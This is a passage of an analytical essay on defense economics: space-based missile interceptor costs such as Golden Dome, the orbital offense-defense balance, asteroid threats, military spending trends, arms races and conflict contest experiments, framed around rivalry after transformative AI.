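Engineers have quantitatively studied one kind of defense near Earth, space-based interceptors. These are small rockets, carried by satellites, that would ram a nuclear missile while its engines were still burning. During this boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the missile is bright and easy to see and has not yet released its warheads and decoys.

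The difficulty is that a satellite in low orbit can't stay above a launch site. It circles the Earth about every 90 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, and the enemy chooses when to launch. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) works out what this means for a defense against the Hwasong-15, a North Korean liquid-fuel missile whose engines burn for 289 seconds. Detecting the missile and calculating its path would take 65 seconds, which leaves about 220 seconds to hit it. An interceptor could reach targets about 1,000 kilometers away in that time. A rough calculation shows how few interceptors would be close enough:

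1. The satellites move over a band between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south. At their altitude, this band has an area of about 400 million square kilometers.
2. A circle 1,000 kilometers in radius has an area of about 3.1 million square kilometers.
3. Dividing the first area by the second gives about 130, so on average only one interceptor in 130 is within reach of a given launch site.

The defender needs an interceptor in range at every moment, not just on average. The American Physical Society estimates that this would take at least 400 interceptors for a single missile. The number rises in proportion to the number of missiles launched together:

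| Type of missile and time allowed to decide whether to fire | One missile | Ten missiles at once |
|---|---:|---:|
| Liquid-fuel, no time | 400 | 4,000 |
| Liquid-fuel, 30 seconds | 500 | 5,500 |
| Solid-fuel, no time | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Solid-fuel, 30 seconds | 3,600 | 36,000 |

These figures assume that every interceptor works and that the defender doesn't try to protect Alaska or the northernmost cities of the mainland. New satellites move into position after about 200 seconds, so a defender could deal with missiles one at a time if the enemy launched them further apart than that, but an enemy that wants to get through will launch them together.

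Solid-fuel missiles burn out sooner than liquid-fuel ones, so stopping them before burnout takes more interceptors. The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 leaves the defender about 120 seconds, compared with 220 for a liquid-fuel missile. The area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of the available time, so losing nearly half the time roughly quadruples the number needed.

The attacker controls most of that time. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) considers a small North Korean base with four launchers and missiles that burn for only 100 seconds. Even if the defender could release its interceptors 30 seconds after launch, it would need more than 5,000 of them. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated that shortening the burn this much would make a missile only 5 percent heavier. North Korea may not be able to build such a missile yet, but a rival can increase the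 number of interceptors the defender needs without adding any missiles.

### The cost-exchange test

In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, set three conditions for deploying missile defenses. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), they had to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition means that stopping one more missile must cost less than adding it, so k must be below 1 for the next unit of attack, whatever it was for earlier units. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, writes that Nitze's conditions have been central to the American debate ever since.

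Space-based interceptors fail this test by a wide margin. The American Physical Society estimates that a system able to stop one Hwasong-15 would cost $8 billion to $13 billion to deploy, while another missile would cost an attacker about $20 million. A system able to stop ten missiles, with 30 seconds allowed for a decision, would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. These figures put k between 400 and 900, which the report rounds up to 1,000. Cheaper satellites and rockets might cut the defender's costs by a factor of ten or more, but a tenfold reduction would still leave k between 40 and 90.

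The latest official figures concern Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the United States. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, or CBO, estimated that a system with roughly the abilities Trump asked for would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Novelly (2026), in *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*, was still citing this estimate in October. Space-based interceptors account for about 60 percent of the total. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* gives the details:

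- The system would keep 7,800 interceptors in orbit so that 20 were always in range, enough to fire two at each of ten missiles. That is 390 in orbit for every one in position.
- Air resistance would bring each satellite down after about five years, so the United States would have to build about 30,000 over 20 years.
- The interceptors would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile the system could engage at once.
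- Launches would account for less than 5 percent of the cost of this layer, so even cheaper rockets would save little.

By this estimate, k is about 3,700 if a missile still costs $20 million. This overstates the defender's disadvantage, because the missile's price leaves out its warhead and 20 years of upkeep. But even if including those made the missile ten times as expensive, k would still be about 370.

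Even so, the interceptors would cost $37 billion a year, only a little over 0.1 percent of US output. The United States can consider such an unfavorable exchange because it is roughly a thousand times richer than North Korea, and because one missile that gets through could kill a million people. The cost-exchange test leaves out both facts, but it does show how quickly the defender's position could get worse. If an enemy spent about $2 billion on 90 more missiles, and the defender's costs rose in proportion, the interceptors would cost $370 billion a year, or more than 1 percent of US output.

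The defender would lose this race against a rival of similar wealth. The CBO expects that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with their existing nuclear forces, and might build more missiles anyway to make sure. The American Physical Society adds that interceptors meant for North Korea would also threaten China's missiles, and could attack satellites, possibly even those in the highest commonly used orbits. This fits Jervis's account of the security dilemma, because other states can't tell whether the system is meant for defense or attack.

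General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, disputes the CBO's figure and says the program will stay within $185 billion. The CBO had to design its own version of the system because the Pentagon had not released its plans, and Novelly reports that the office got its first briefing only in September. Its estimate may therefore differ greatly from the cost of what the government builds. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Guetlein as calling the interceptors "an economics and scalability problem" rather than a problem of physics. That description is fair, but the economics are bad largely because of the physics, since a satellite in low orbit cannot stay over North Korea.

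Guetlein has also told Congress that the Pentagon won't buy the interceptors if they cost too much. A government that stops at some price does not have an unlimited demand for safety, and it can fall back on the threat of retaliation, which costs far less. The Atlantic Council, a think tank that supports Golden Dome, replies that North Korea and Iran might not be deterrable in the usual way. If a future rival can't be deterred by the threat of retaliation, interceptors may be the only defense left, despite their cost.

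### Whether orbit favors attack

Satellites can be targets as well as defenses. They move along predictable paths, and armor adds weight that makes them more expensive to launch. Van Son's *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain* quotes the space security expert Brad Townsend, who summarizes the usual view as "the bullet is always cheaper than the target".

Van Son argues that large constellations have reversed this. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, had about 3,300 satellites when Van Son wrote, and each cost about $1.84 million to build and launch. The missile that the United States used to destroy one of its own satellites in 2008 cost about $9.5 million. An attacker would spend about five times as much as the defender lost, and Starlink's users would hardly notice, because their terminals would connect to another satellite. Van Son's case has since become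 stronger, because Starlink has grown to about 10,500 satellites, according to Stein and colleagues, and the newest version of the missile costs nearly $30 million.

*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz 2025, *Space and Defense*) takes the opposite view, arguing that space favors the side that seizes the initiative. On Earth, defenders can usually hide, fortify their positions and stay close to their supplies. Kleitz argues that they lose these advantages in space because it is transparent and remote from everyone's bases, and that the forces that normally halt an offensive on Earth are weaker there. On this view, the best defense is an immediate counterattack. Kleitz doesn't think this makes war inevitable, since deterrence and arms control could reduce the temptation to strike first.

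Van Son's calculation is based on an expensive missile designed for another purpose. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, of small rockets built to destroy undefended interceptor satellites. The estimated cost ratio was about 40 to 1 in the attacker's favor. Modern anti-satellite missiles probably cost much more than the study assumed, but a party with automated factories might make them cheaply. An attacker could also set off a nuclear explosion in orbit, which could damage every satellite in its line of sight and leave radiation that ruins others later.

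How well a satellite system withstands attack also depends on its purpose. An internet network can lose a hundred satellites and keep working, but a missile shield needs particular satellites in a particular place. In the CBO's design, an attacker that destroyed the 20 interceptors in range of its launch site would open a gap for perhaps three minutes, long enough to launch. At $30 million per missile, and with no misses, the attacker would need $600 million worth of missiles to open this gap in a $743 billion system. Van Son is probably right about services that many interchangeable machines can provide, and Kleitz about anything that has to survive at a known place and time. A habitat with a million people in it is much more like the second case, while an AI system with copies on thousands of satellites might be more like the first.

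### Asteroids and unknown attackers

Moving further from Earth might not solve the problem of surprise. Branwen (2009), in *Colder wars*, an essay inspired by the novel *Ender's Game*, imagines a cold war in space in which rivals can redirect asteroids at each other's planets. Branwen thinks defenders would be open to attack from many directions, with no fortifications and nowhere to retreat and regroup. They might not see an asteroid in time to strike back. Even if they did, they might not know whom to strike, because the attacker could have stolen the asteroid or disguised its origin.

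A rocky asteroid one kilometer wide, hitting the Earth at 20 kilometers per second, would release roughly ten times as much energy as all the world's nuclear weapons. It could kill a large part of the population, though it wouldn't break the Earth apart. Aiming it might not take much energy. If an asteroid's path would narrowly miss the Earth, changing its speed by a few centimeters per second years in advance could be enough to cause a collision.

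The defender can use the same method. Ignoring gravity, moving an asteroid sideways by the Earth's radius means changing its velocity by about 2 centimeters per second if the defender acts ten years before impact, and by about 7 meters per second with ten days left. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how early the defender detects the threat, if at all. Branwen and Sandberg disagree mainly about detection. Sandberg expects a long journey to give months of warning, while Branwen doubts that anyone would be watching the right part of the sky.

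Sandberg's assumption seems safer for large asteroids. The asteroid belt has between one and two million asteroids more than a kilometer wide, and a civilization with industry across the solar system could track all of them and investigate any that changed course. This need has a limit, because a rival's growth doesn't create more asteroids. Small, dark projectiles would be harder to find, and a rich rival could make as many as it liked.

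Unknown attackers are harder to deter, because deterrence works only if the victim can punish the right party. Tracking might show where someone pushed an asteroid, but not who did it or who paid for it. If several rivals have the means to attack anonymously, each has less to fear from retaliation, and a victim that retaliates against the wrong one starts a second war. Parties in this position would have good reason to want inspectors at every large engine and mass launcher in the solar system, including their own.

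### When one party industrializes space first

One party might build large, self-replicating industry in space years before anyone else. Suppose it starts with 1 percent of the power humanity now controls and doubles this every year. After about 20 years, it would control as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. After about 52 years, it would use the Sun's entire output. A rival that started five years later and grew at the same rate would have 1/32 as much power throughout, and would hold about 3 percent of the Sun's output once the two had claimed all of it. A rival that started ten years later would hold 0.1 percent.

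A party that stayed on Earth would have far less, because Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and generating much more power than that on its surface would overheat the planet. To survive an all-out attack by the owner of the rest, a defender on Earth would need k to be at most about one in two billion. Estimates of k for space-based interceptors are in the hundreds or thousands. Missile defense is unusually hard, but no plausible improvement would reduce k by a factor of about a trillion.

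The early years may matter more than the final shares of resources. Anyone leaving Earth has to launch large rockets, which are bright, slow at first and easy to track. Weapons that can stop a missile during its boost phase could stop these rockets too. Stein and colleagues warn that a highly automated system might hit peaceful space launches by mistake, and a hostile owner could hit them deliberately. Today, a blockade of the whole planet would be prohibitively expensive because so many of the satellites would be out of position at any given time. A party with factories on the Moon or among the asteroids might be able to build four million interceptors, enough at the American Physical Society's ratio to stop 10,000 liquid-fuel rockets at once. Its rivals would then be unable to expand, even if they later wanted to.

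This is a strong argument for defenders to expand early, but the first mover would be vulnerable. Its first factories would probably depend on supplies from Earth and follow known orbits within range of its rivals' weapons. Its citizens would still live on Earth, where nuclear retaliation could reach them, and a rival that could credibly threaten them would not need to match every factory. Both vulnerabilities would shrink as the leader's industry moved further away and its interceptors improved, and an AI system with no human population to protect might never have the second. A rival that saw them shrinking might attack while it still could.

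The leader might have little reason to attack Earth, since taking its sunlight would increase the leader's power by one part in two billion. A leader motivated by gain could leave Earth alone and lose almost nothing, much as Drexler would predict. But removing a weak neighbor might also take almost no resources, and a leader worried about what the neighbor might build in a thousand years could decide to do it. The people on Earth would be relying on the goodwill of the leader and of whoever controlled its factories later.

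Racing to expand through the solar system would create a security dilemma, because rivals could see even industrial projects as threats. A large mirror near the Sun, for example, can power a factory or burn a city. If all the rivals expanded at full speed, they might end up with the same shares of resources as before, but with much more powerful weapons and less time to react to an attack.

A defender might be able to avoid both extremes by hiding a small force among the asteroids that could strike back if anyone attacked Earth. The difficulty of finding objects in space, which Branwen's essay treats as an advantage for attackers, would also help this force survive. Like the missile submarines that Jervis described, it wouldn't need to match its rival's strength. But it would have to leave Earth before anyone could block its launch, so even a party that wanted nothing else from space would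 have a reason to go there early.

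## What states have spent on security as they grew richer

Military budgets are the longest record of how rivals behave as they get richer. If states needed only a fixed amount of protection, their budgets would eventually level off, and defense would take an ever smaller share of output. If they needed to keep up with rivals that were also growing, their budgets would grow about as fast as the economy. World military spending since 1960 falls between these two patterns, and which one it resembles more depends on the starting year.

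### World spending since the Cold War

SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that governments spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025, more than in any earlier year it has recorded. This was 2.5 percent of world output, the highest share since 2009. The table puts the figure beside earlier years, after removing inflation:

| Year | Spending, billions of 2017 dollars | Share of world output |
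|---|---:|---:|
| 1988 | 1,493 | no comparable figure |
| 1990 | 1,411 | 3.1–3.9% |
| 1992 | 1,163 | 3.3% |
| 1998 | 1,014 | 2.6% |
| 2014 | 1,680 | 2.1% |
| 2017 | 1,727 | 2.2% |
| 2025 | about 2,400 | 2.5% |

The amounts up to 2017 come from SIPRI's *Military expenditure by region in constant US dollars, 1988-2018* (2019). The last amount is approximate because it extends that older series using the 41 percent real growth that SIPRI reports for 2016 to 2025. The range for 1990 reflects disagreement among the data sources that Gupta, McDonald and colleagues compared in *Spending on health and education gaining on military spending in HIPC countries*. Sköns, Courades Allebeck and colleagues give the share for 1998, and Global Issues' *$1.7 Trillion Global Spending on Military in 2017* (2018) gives the shares for 1992, 2014 and 2017.

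Over a longer period, the share of world output spent on the military has fallen from 6 percent in 1960 to just over 2 percent in recent years, while the amount spent has roughly tripled, according to Our World in Data's *Long-run trends in military spending and personnel*. This implies that world output grew about eightfold, or three doublings, and that military spending rose about 44 percent with each doubling. The same source reports that spending per person has fluctuated around a fairly constant level since 1960, which is what we would expect if each person needed a fixed amount of protection however rich the world became.

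Since 1998, however, spending has more than doubled, and its share of output is almost the same as it was then. Spending per person has risen by nearly 30 percent since 2016. Much of the long decline in the share came with the end of the Cold War, so it may reflect the end of a rivalry more than rising wealth.

That ending also gives a rough test of whether states disarm when a threat disappears. Between 1988 and 1998, military spending in the former Soviet republics that SIPRI groups as Eastern Europe fell by 94 percent, from $290 billion to $18 billion. North America's fell by 32 percent and Western Europe's by 14 percent. The United States could have cut far more if its forces had existed only to match Soviet ones. Perlo-Freeman's *The backdating of SIPRI military expenditure data* describes a ratchet in American budgets. They peaked in 1953, 1968, 1986 and 2010, and after each peak they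 fell but stayed above the level from which that rise had begun.

The states that have most increased military spending as a share of output since 2016 are mainly those with a neighbor that has become more frightening. By SIPRI's figures, Poland went from 1.9 to 4.5 percent, Germany from 1.1 to 2.3 and Japan from 0.9 to 1.4. NATO's members have agreed to aim for 5 percent by 2035, including 1.5 percent for less strictly military purposes such as protecting infrastructure. The American share fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.1 percent. China kept its share at about 1.7 percent while its spending grew by 62 percent. A stable share can still alarm neighbors, since Japan and Taiwan have to worry about the size of China's forces, whatever share of its output they take up.

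States spend a much larger share of their output on security during war. Ukraine spent 3.7 percent of its output on its armed forces in 2016 and 40 percent in 2025, which is close to the United States' share at the height of the Second World War. Ukraine could spend this much partly because its allies sent $52 billion to support its budget. The low peacetime shares of most countries are evidence of what states pay to avoid war, but they are weak evidence of what states would pay to avoid losing one.

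### What moves a military budget

World totals can't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of rivals, because both changed at once. Statistical studies try to separate them by comparing many countries over many years. *Impacts of neighboring countries on military expenditures* (Yesilyurt and Elhorst, 2017) analyzes 144 countries from 1993 to 2007. It controls for fixed differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries in the same year, so that a permanently militarized state or a worldwide recession would not distort the result.

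They found that when a country's neighbors raised the share of output they spent on arms by 10 percent (from 2 to 2.2 percent of output, say), the country raised its own share by about 2.4 percent in the same year. Most of each year's budget carries over from the year before, so their coefficients imply a rise of about 5 percent if the neighbors' increase lasts. Each response is smaller than the increase that caused it, so the process settles, as a Richardson arms race does when fatigue outweighs reaction. But by the same coefficients, mutual reaction roughly doubles the long-run effect of any lasting shock that makes every country want more arms.

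The main estimate is that when a country's output grows by 10 percent, its military spending rises by about 7 percent in the short run, or nearly 9 percent using a second set of spending data. The long-run estimate is about 2 percent, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. All three estimates are below 10 percent, which suggests that as countries grow richer, they spend more on defense but a smaller share of their output. The exception is the Americas, where military spending rose faster than output.

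The political system has a small effect. Moving a country from the most autocratic to the most democratic end of a 21-point scale would lower its military share by about a sixth. Voters have other uses for the money, whereas a dictator may need the army to stay in power.

The design limits what can be learned about rivals from these numbers. A neighbor may be an ally or an enemy, and in the dataset behind the main results, shared borders predicted spending much better than a list of enemies did. Some of the apparent reaction could therefore be neighbors responding to the same regional danger. The years covered also fall between the Cold War and the present rivalry among the great powers, when few large states were in arms races. Finally, the method removes changes common to all countries, so it largely discards the effects of a worldwide boom, which is the case that matters most for the far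 future.

Measuring the danger directly gives a stronger result. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, estimated how likely each of 165 countries was to enter a deadly clash with another state in each year from 1950 to 2000, then compared these probabilities with military budgets. A rise of one percentage point in the probability went with about 3 percent more military spending. At that rate, a country whose annual risk rose from 2 to 12 percent would spend about a third more, a large increase but far less than it could afford.

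Poverty can also reduce spending when the danger has not changed. Hewitt (1993), in *Military Expenditures 1972-1990*, studied 125 countries to explain why the share of world output spent on armed forces fell by more than 20 percent between 1985 and 1990. Economic decline in developing countries was one reason. Clements, Gupta and Khamidova (2019), in *Is Military Spending Converging Across Countries?*, found that countries have been converging into three groups that spend different shares of output on the military. The group that accounts for 90 percent of world military spending has kept its share persistently high. IMF (2021) figures show that the average across all countries fell from 3.6 percent in 1970–90 to 1.9 percent in 2010–19, but this average counts Malta as heavily as the United States, which makes the decline look more general than it is.

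All these studies depend on budgets that governments often hide or misreport. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing values and measurement error threaten the validity of existing findings. The broad conclusion that states respond to both danger and income, usually by less than the full amount, is more secure than any individual estimate.

### The Anglo-German naval race

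Averages across 144 countries include many pairs of states that have no quarrel. The worry about unlimited demands is about rivals like Britain and Germany before 1914, which openly set their targets in relation to each other.

Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet. Admiral Tirpitz, who designed the program, wanted about two ships for every three of Britain's, so that Britain would risk crippling losses in any attack. Britain, which lived on imported food, wanted a fleet that no rival could threaten. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and more heavily armed than earlier battleships that it made them obsolete, including Britain's own. Britain's lead in older ships now mattered much less, so Germany could compete by building new ones, and from 1908 it began four large ships a year. A public panic in 1909 led Britain to order eight in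 one year instead of the four the government had originally planned.

British naval spending rose from about £31 million in 1907–08 to about £49 million in 1913–14. In 1912 Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would aim to have 60 percent more dreadnoughts (large modern warships) than Germany, and would build two more for each one that Germany added to its existing plans. When war began in 1914, Britain had 29 of these ships and Germany had 17.

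Britain's naval needs depended almost entirely on the size of rival fleets, yet its navy took only about 2 percent of national income, and all its armed forces together took little more than 3 percent. The naval race with Germany had also slowed before the First World War. Germany faced France and Russia on land, and from 1912 it gave priority to its army. In 1913 Tirpitz publicly accepted a ratio of 16 British ships to 10 German ones. He had wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's all along, which would have been only a few ships larger.

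The race ended partly because Germany, the poorer rival, had a worse enemy elsewhere. If Germany had been an island with twice Britain's income, meeting the same target would have cost Britain several times as much, and Britain might have had to give it up. A change in technology may also erase much of a large lead. Britain had spent decades building up its advantage in older battleships, and it lost most of that advantage when it introduced the *Dreadnought*.

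### Nuclear warheads and the size of a deterrent

Jervis's point that a secure ability to retaliate limits how many weapons a state needs can be put as a formula. The number of warheads required is

N = R / (s × (1 − p))

where R is the number that must reach the enemy, s is the fraction that survives a first strike, and p is the fraction of the survivors that the enemy's defenses stop. If R is 100, half the force survives and nobody has defenses, N is 200. The rival's wealth and the size of its arsenal appear nowhere in the formula, so they matter only if they let the rival destroy or intercept more of the force.

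In the 1960s the Pentagon under Robert McNamara calculated how quickly the returns from additional warheads diminish. Delivering 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy about 76 percent of Soviet industry. Delivering 800 would raise these figures to 39 and 77 percent. Although deterrence required a limited number of warheads, the United States had about 31,000 by 1967, and the Soviet Union later built about 40,000. Both governments wanted much more than deterrence. They aimed many of their weapons at each other's missiles and bases, so each new missile on one side became another target for the other.

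*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, since updated by the Federation of American Scientists) estimates that the world total of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. Most of the decline came in the 1990s, when the two largest nuclear powers had stopped expecting to fight each other. The 83 percent fall may therefore reflect the end of a rivalry as well as a limit to how many warheads states need.

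Smaller nuclear powers give better evidence that security needs have a limit. No country except the United States and Russia has more than several hundred warheads. France has 370 to Russia's 5,420 and has shown no wish to match it. Pakistan has 170 and India 190, though India's economy is about ten times as large. China kept fewer than 300 for decades while its economy grew more than twentyfold. During that period, China's need for nuclear security was much more like the need for housing, which can be met, than like a need to stay ahead of rivals.

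China now has about 620, and the US Department of Defense has predicted that it will have about 1,000 by 2030. The formula shows two ways in which a need that once had a limit can start growing again:

- **Missile defense.** If defenses stop half of the surviving warheads, the 200 in the example become 400. Chinese officials have long objected to American missile defenses for this reason, and Golden Dome would add to their concern.
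- **A third power.** A country that wants to retaliate against two enemies at once must double its force again, to 800. American strategists now argue about whether to do this, since their arsenal has to deter both Russia and a much stronger China.

China may also have other motives, such as prestige or more freedom to act in a war over Taiwan. Better sensors could have a larger effect than either defenses or a third power. If the enemy could find submarines and mobile launchers, so that only a tenth of the force survived, the 800 would rise to 4,000.

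The number of warheads ready for military use has risen for nine years in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The total number of warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones, and SIPRI expects that new warheads will soon be added faster than old ones are dismantled. New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' deployed long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

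### States that spend little

Some states have stayed almost entirely out of arms races. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948, and Iceland has had no standing army in modern times. Switzerland spends only 0.8 percent of its output on its army, and Mexico 0.7 percent. The study of 144 countries leaves out Costa Rica and Iceland, and it could not easily have included a state that spends nothing, because it uses the logarithm of spending. Research on military budgets therefore tends to leave out the states that have shown the most restraint.

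Costa Rica gave up its army partly for domestic political reasons, since a country without one is harder to take over in a coup. But within weeks, armed exiles crossed the border from Nicaragua. Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States, whose investigators and diplomatic pressure helped end the incursion. Exiles invaded from Nicaragua again in 1955, and the OAS again helped stop them. This time the United States also sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each.

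Geography didn't keep Iceland safe either. Britain occupied it in May 1940, despite its neutrality, to keep Germany from doing so first. After the war Iceland joined NATO, and American forces stayed there until 2006. Switzerland has mountains and a long tradition of military service, and its three largest neighbors, Germany, France and Italy, all belong to NATO. Kuwait received protection only after Iraq had conquered it in 1990. The next year, according to Perlo-Freeman, Kuwait's military spending exceeded its entire economic output, partly because it was repaying the countries that had liberated it.

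Protectors seem to explain most of these cases, though distance and difficult terrain make protection cheaper to provide. Restraint matters too, because many states with equally good protectors keep large forces. Mexico is harder to classify. The United States spends about 70 times as much on its military, and Mexico doesn't try to offset that because no budget it could raise would be enough. Mexico lost about half its territory to the United States in the nineteenth century. It has been safe since then, even though the United States could conquer it, mainly because the United States has had little to gain from doing so.

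The owner of a single star beside a galactic power might, like Mexico today, spend very little on defense. An observer could not tell from that budget whether the owner was secure or unable to resist.

### Why the offense-defense balance is hard to test

If the offense-defense balance determines how much security costs, states should spend less when defense has the advantage. Nobody has tested this convincingly, because nobody has a reliable measure of the balance over time. The budget studies include income, wars, political systems and neighbors' spending, but nothing corresponding to the defense cost ratio, k.

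In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy reviewed attempts to classify historical periods by whether attack or defense had the advantage. Scholars had defined the advantage in incompatible ways, such as by the ease of taking territory, the relative cost of attack and defense, or the benefit of striking first, and they disagreed about which side had it in several long periods. Levy concluded that the concept of an offense-defense balance was too vague to be of much use in theory. Keir Lieber later examined railroads, artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found that only nuclear weapons had affected war and politics in roughly the way offense-defense theory predicts.

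Estimating k is also difficult because the same weapons can favor either side. On the Somme in 1916, British and French armies advanced about 10 kilometers in four and a half months. In March 1918 German troops advanced about 65 kilometers in two weeks, against much the same machine guns, trenches and artillery. Stephen Biddle attributes the difference to the German tactic of attacking in small groups after a short bombardment, using cover and bypassing strongpoints. If Biddle is right, k depends heavily on skill, and an estimate based only on technology could be wrong by a large factor.

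Lieber argues from newer archival work that German planners in 1914 privately expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway. This also disputes the usual account, in which leaders misjudged the balance between offense and defense and expected a quick victory. Better information about the advantages of defense might have prevented the war if the usual account is right, but would have changed little if Lieber is. Both accounts give reason to doubt that a low k will by itself keep rivals calm, since leaders may fail to see it or may attack in spite of it.

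The theory's logic still holds despite these criticisms, because a wall that costs a tenth as much as the force needed to break it still helps its owner. But the criticisms do mean that calculations of k for weapons nobody has used, including weapons for war in space, should have wide margins of error.

### What carries over to AI-run economies

If military spending kept rising by 44 percent with each doubling of output, a thousandfold increase in output would multiply it by about 39, and its share of output would fall from 2.5 to about 0.1 percent. That would fit easily within the generous-share proposal. But the extrapolation depends on several things that transformative AI could change.

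As people grew richer over the last century, they asked for health care, pensions and schools, which competed with the military for money. Total government spending rose as a share of output in most countries, while the military's share fell. If ordinary wants were already satisfied, a government might be able to double its defense budget with almost no loss that its citizens would notice. The benefit of added protection might be tiny too, but fewer other wants would compete for the money. The generous-share proposal is attractive because private wants can be satisfied, but that could also increase the share that goes to arms.

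Armies have also needed soldiers, who have to be recruited and paid. Families object to casualties, and taxpayers object to the cost. Automated forces would weaken all of these limits, and a government that drew its income from automated industry would rely less on taxpayers. The finding that democracies spend less might then no longer hold, because it depends on ordinary people's power over the budget.

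Past rivals also grew at fairly similar rates and could watch each other's progress. A battleship took two or three years to build in a shipyard that foreign spies could visit, so Britain had time to respond to each German program. If automated industry doubles every year, a state that adjusts its budget a few percent at a time could not make up for even a short delay.

The nuclear record is a better guide to security needs after transformative AI, because nuclear deterrence depends on which weapons would survive an attack, not on growth rates. But AI might make weapons harder to hide, and some AI systems would have no cities for an opponent to threaten.

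## Experiments with people and with AI models

In history, wealth, rivals and weapons all change together, so it is hard to tell whether getting richer makes people calmer or only better armed. An experimenter can give people more money and leave everything else the same, but the stakes are usually a few dollars.

### Spending to win a prize

Economists often study conflict with a contest in which subjects buy chances to win a prize. A subject's chance of winning equals their share of all the money spent, and nobody gets back what they spent. If n players compete for a prize worth V, and each cares only about money and expects the others to reason the same way, each should spend

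(n − 1)V / n²

With two players and a prize of $8, this comes to $2 each. The chance of winning is determined as in the contest over joint output with a decisiveness of 1, but here the prize is fixed.

People usually spend far more than the formula predicts. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 studies and found significant overspending in 28 of them. The median excess was 72 percent across all 30 studies, and the excess ranged from 10 to 256 percent among the 28. In several studies, the average subject lost money.

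Overspending also increases with the number of rivals. The table uses results that Sheremeta reports from an experiment by Lim and colleagues to work out how much of the prize's value the players used up between them:

| Players | Predicted total spending, as a share of the prize | Overspending | Actual total spending, as a share of the prize |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
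| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

Some of the excess comes from mistakes. A confused subject who picks a number at random will pick a higher one, on average, if the budget is larger. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, the predicted amount was 22.5. Subjects spent an average of 29.3 when they had 60 to spend and 21.0 when they had 40.

Many subjects also enjoy winning. At the end of another experiment, Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, and more than 40 percent of subjects still paid for a chance to win it. Those who paid more for the worthless prize had tended to pay more for the real ones. This looks like a desire for status, so contest games probably exaggerate what people would spend if they only wanted to be safe. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta 2018) reports that most of the theory's predictions about the direction of changes hold, even though subjects spend more than it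 predicts.

### Giving everyone a bigger budget

The formula includes the prize and the number of players but not their budgets, so players who can already afford the predicted amount should not spend more when they get richer. *The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019) tested this with 357 students at a British university. Groups of three competed for 180 tokens in each of 25 rounds, and the formula predicted each player would spend 40 per round. Some groups had budgets of 90 tokens per player per round, some 180 and some 540. A fourth set of players had budgets of 180 and also received a single payment of 360 that they could keep but not use in the contest.

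| Budget per round | Extra payment | Average spending | Share of budget |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 | none | 46.4 | 52% |
| 180 | none | 69.5 | 39% |
| 540 | none | 45.9 | 8% |
| 180 | 360, once | 46.6 | 26% |

Spending rose by half when the budget doubled, then fell back when the budget tripled. Baik and colleagues attribute the rise to mistakes and to the lower cost of spending a token when people have more of them. They attribute the fall to wealth, because 180 more tokens mean less to someone who already has plenty. The fourth group supports this explanation, since its members could spend as much as the second group but behaved like the richest one. However, the explanation assumes that people dislike risk, and subjects' attitudes to risk in a separate task did not predict their spending. The pattern may be fairly general. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*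 (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reports that in pooled data from 30 contests, overspending also rises and then falls as budgets grow relative to the prize.

This is the best experimental evidence that abundance can reduce conflict, and it fits Drexler's argument that rich parties have little reason to fight over a larger share. But the result depends on the prize staying the same. If the prize had tripled along with the budget, the formula would have predicted spending of 120 tokens instead of 40. After transformative AI, what rivals could take from each other would grow with their wealth, so the experiment is a better guide to whether the owner of a galaxy would fight over one more star than to whether it would fight over another galaxy.

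The game also leaves out fear. Players couldn't take each other's unspent money, so nobody had to spend anything to keep what they had.

### Striking first out of fear

Other experiments remove the prize, so attacking brings no gain except safety. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) used a game in which two players each start with 500 yen, about $5, and can press a button to attack. If neither presses it, both keep their money. A player who presses first pays 100 yen, and the other loses 400 and can no longer strike back.

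A purely selfish player who trusted the other not to attack would never attack. If a player instead believes the other will attack with probability q, and both are equally fast, attacking leaves the player with an average of 400(1 − q) + 250q yen, and waiting leaves 500(1 − q) + 100q. Attacking is better if q is more than 40 percent. In the experiment, about 40 percent of individuals who faced another individual attacked, so anyone who estimated the risk correctly had almost no reason to prefer either choice. Multiplying all the sums by a million would leave the threshold at 40 percent, so wealth alone does not remove this kind of fear if an attack can destroy the same fraction of it.

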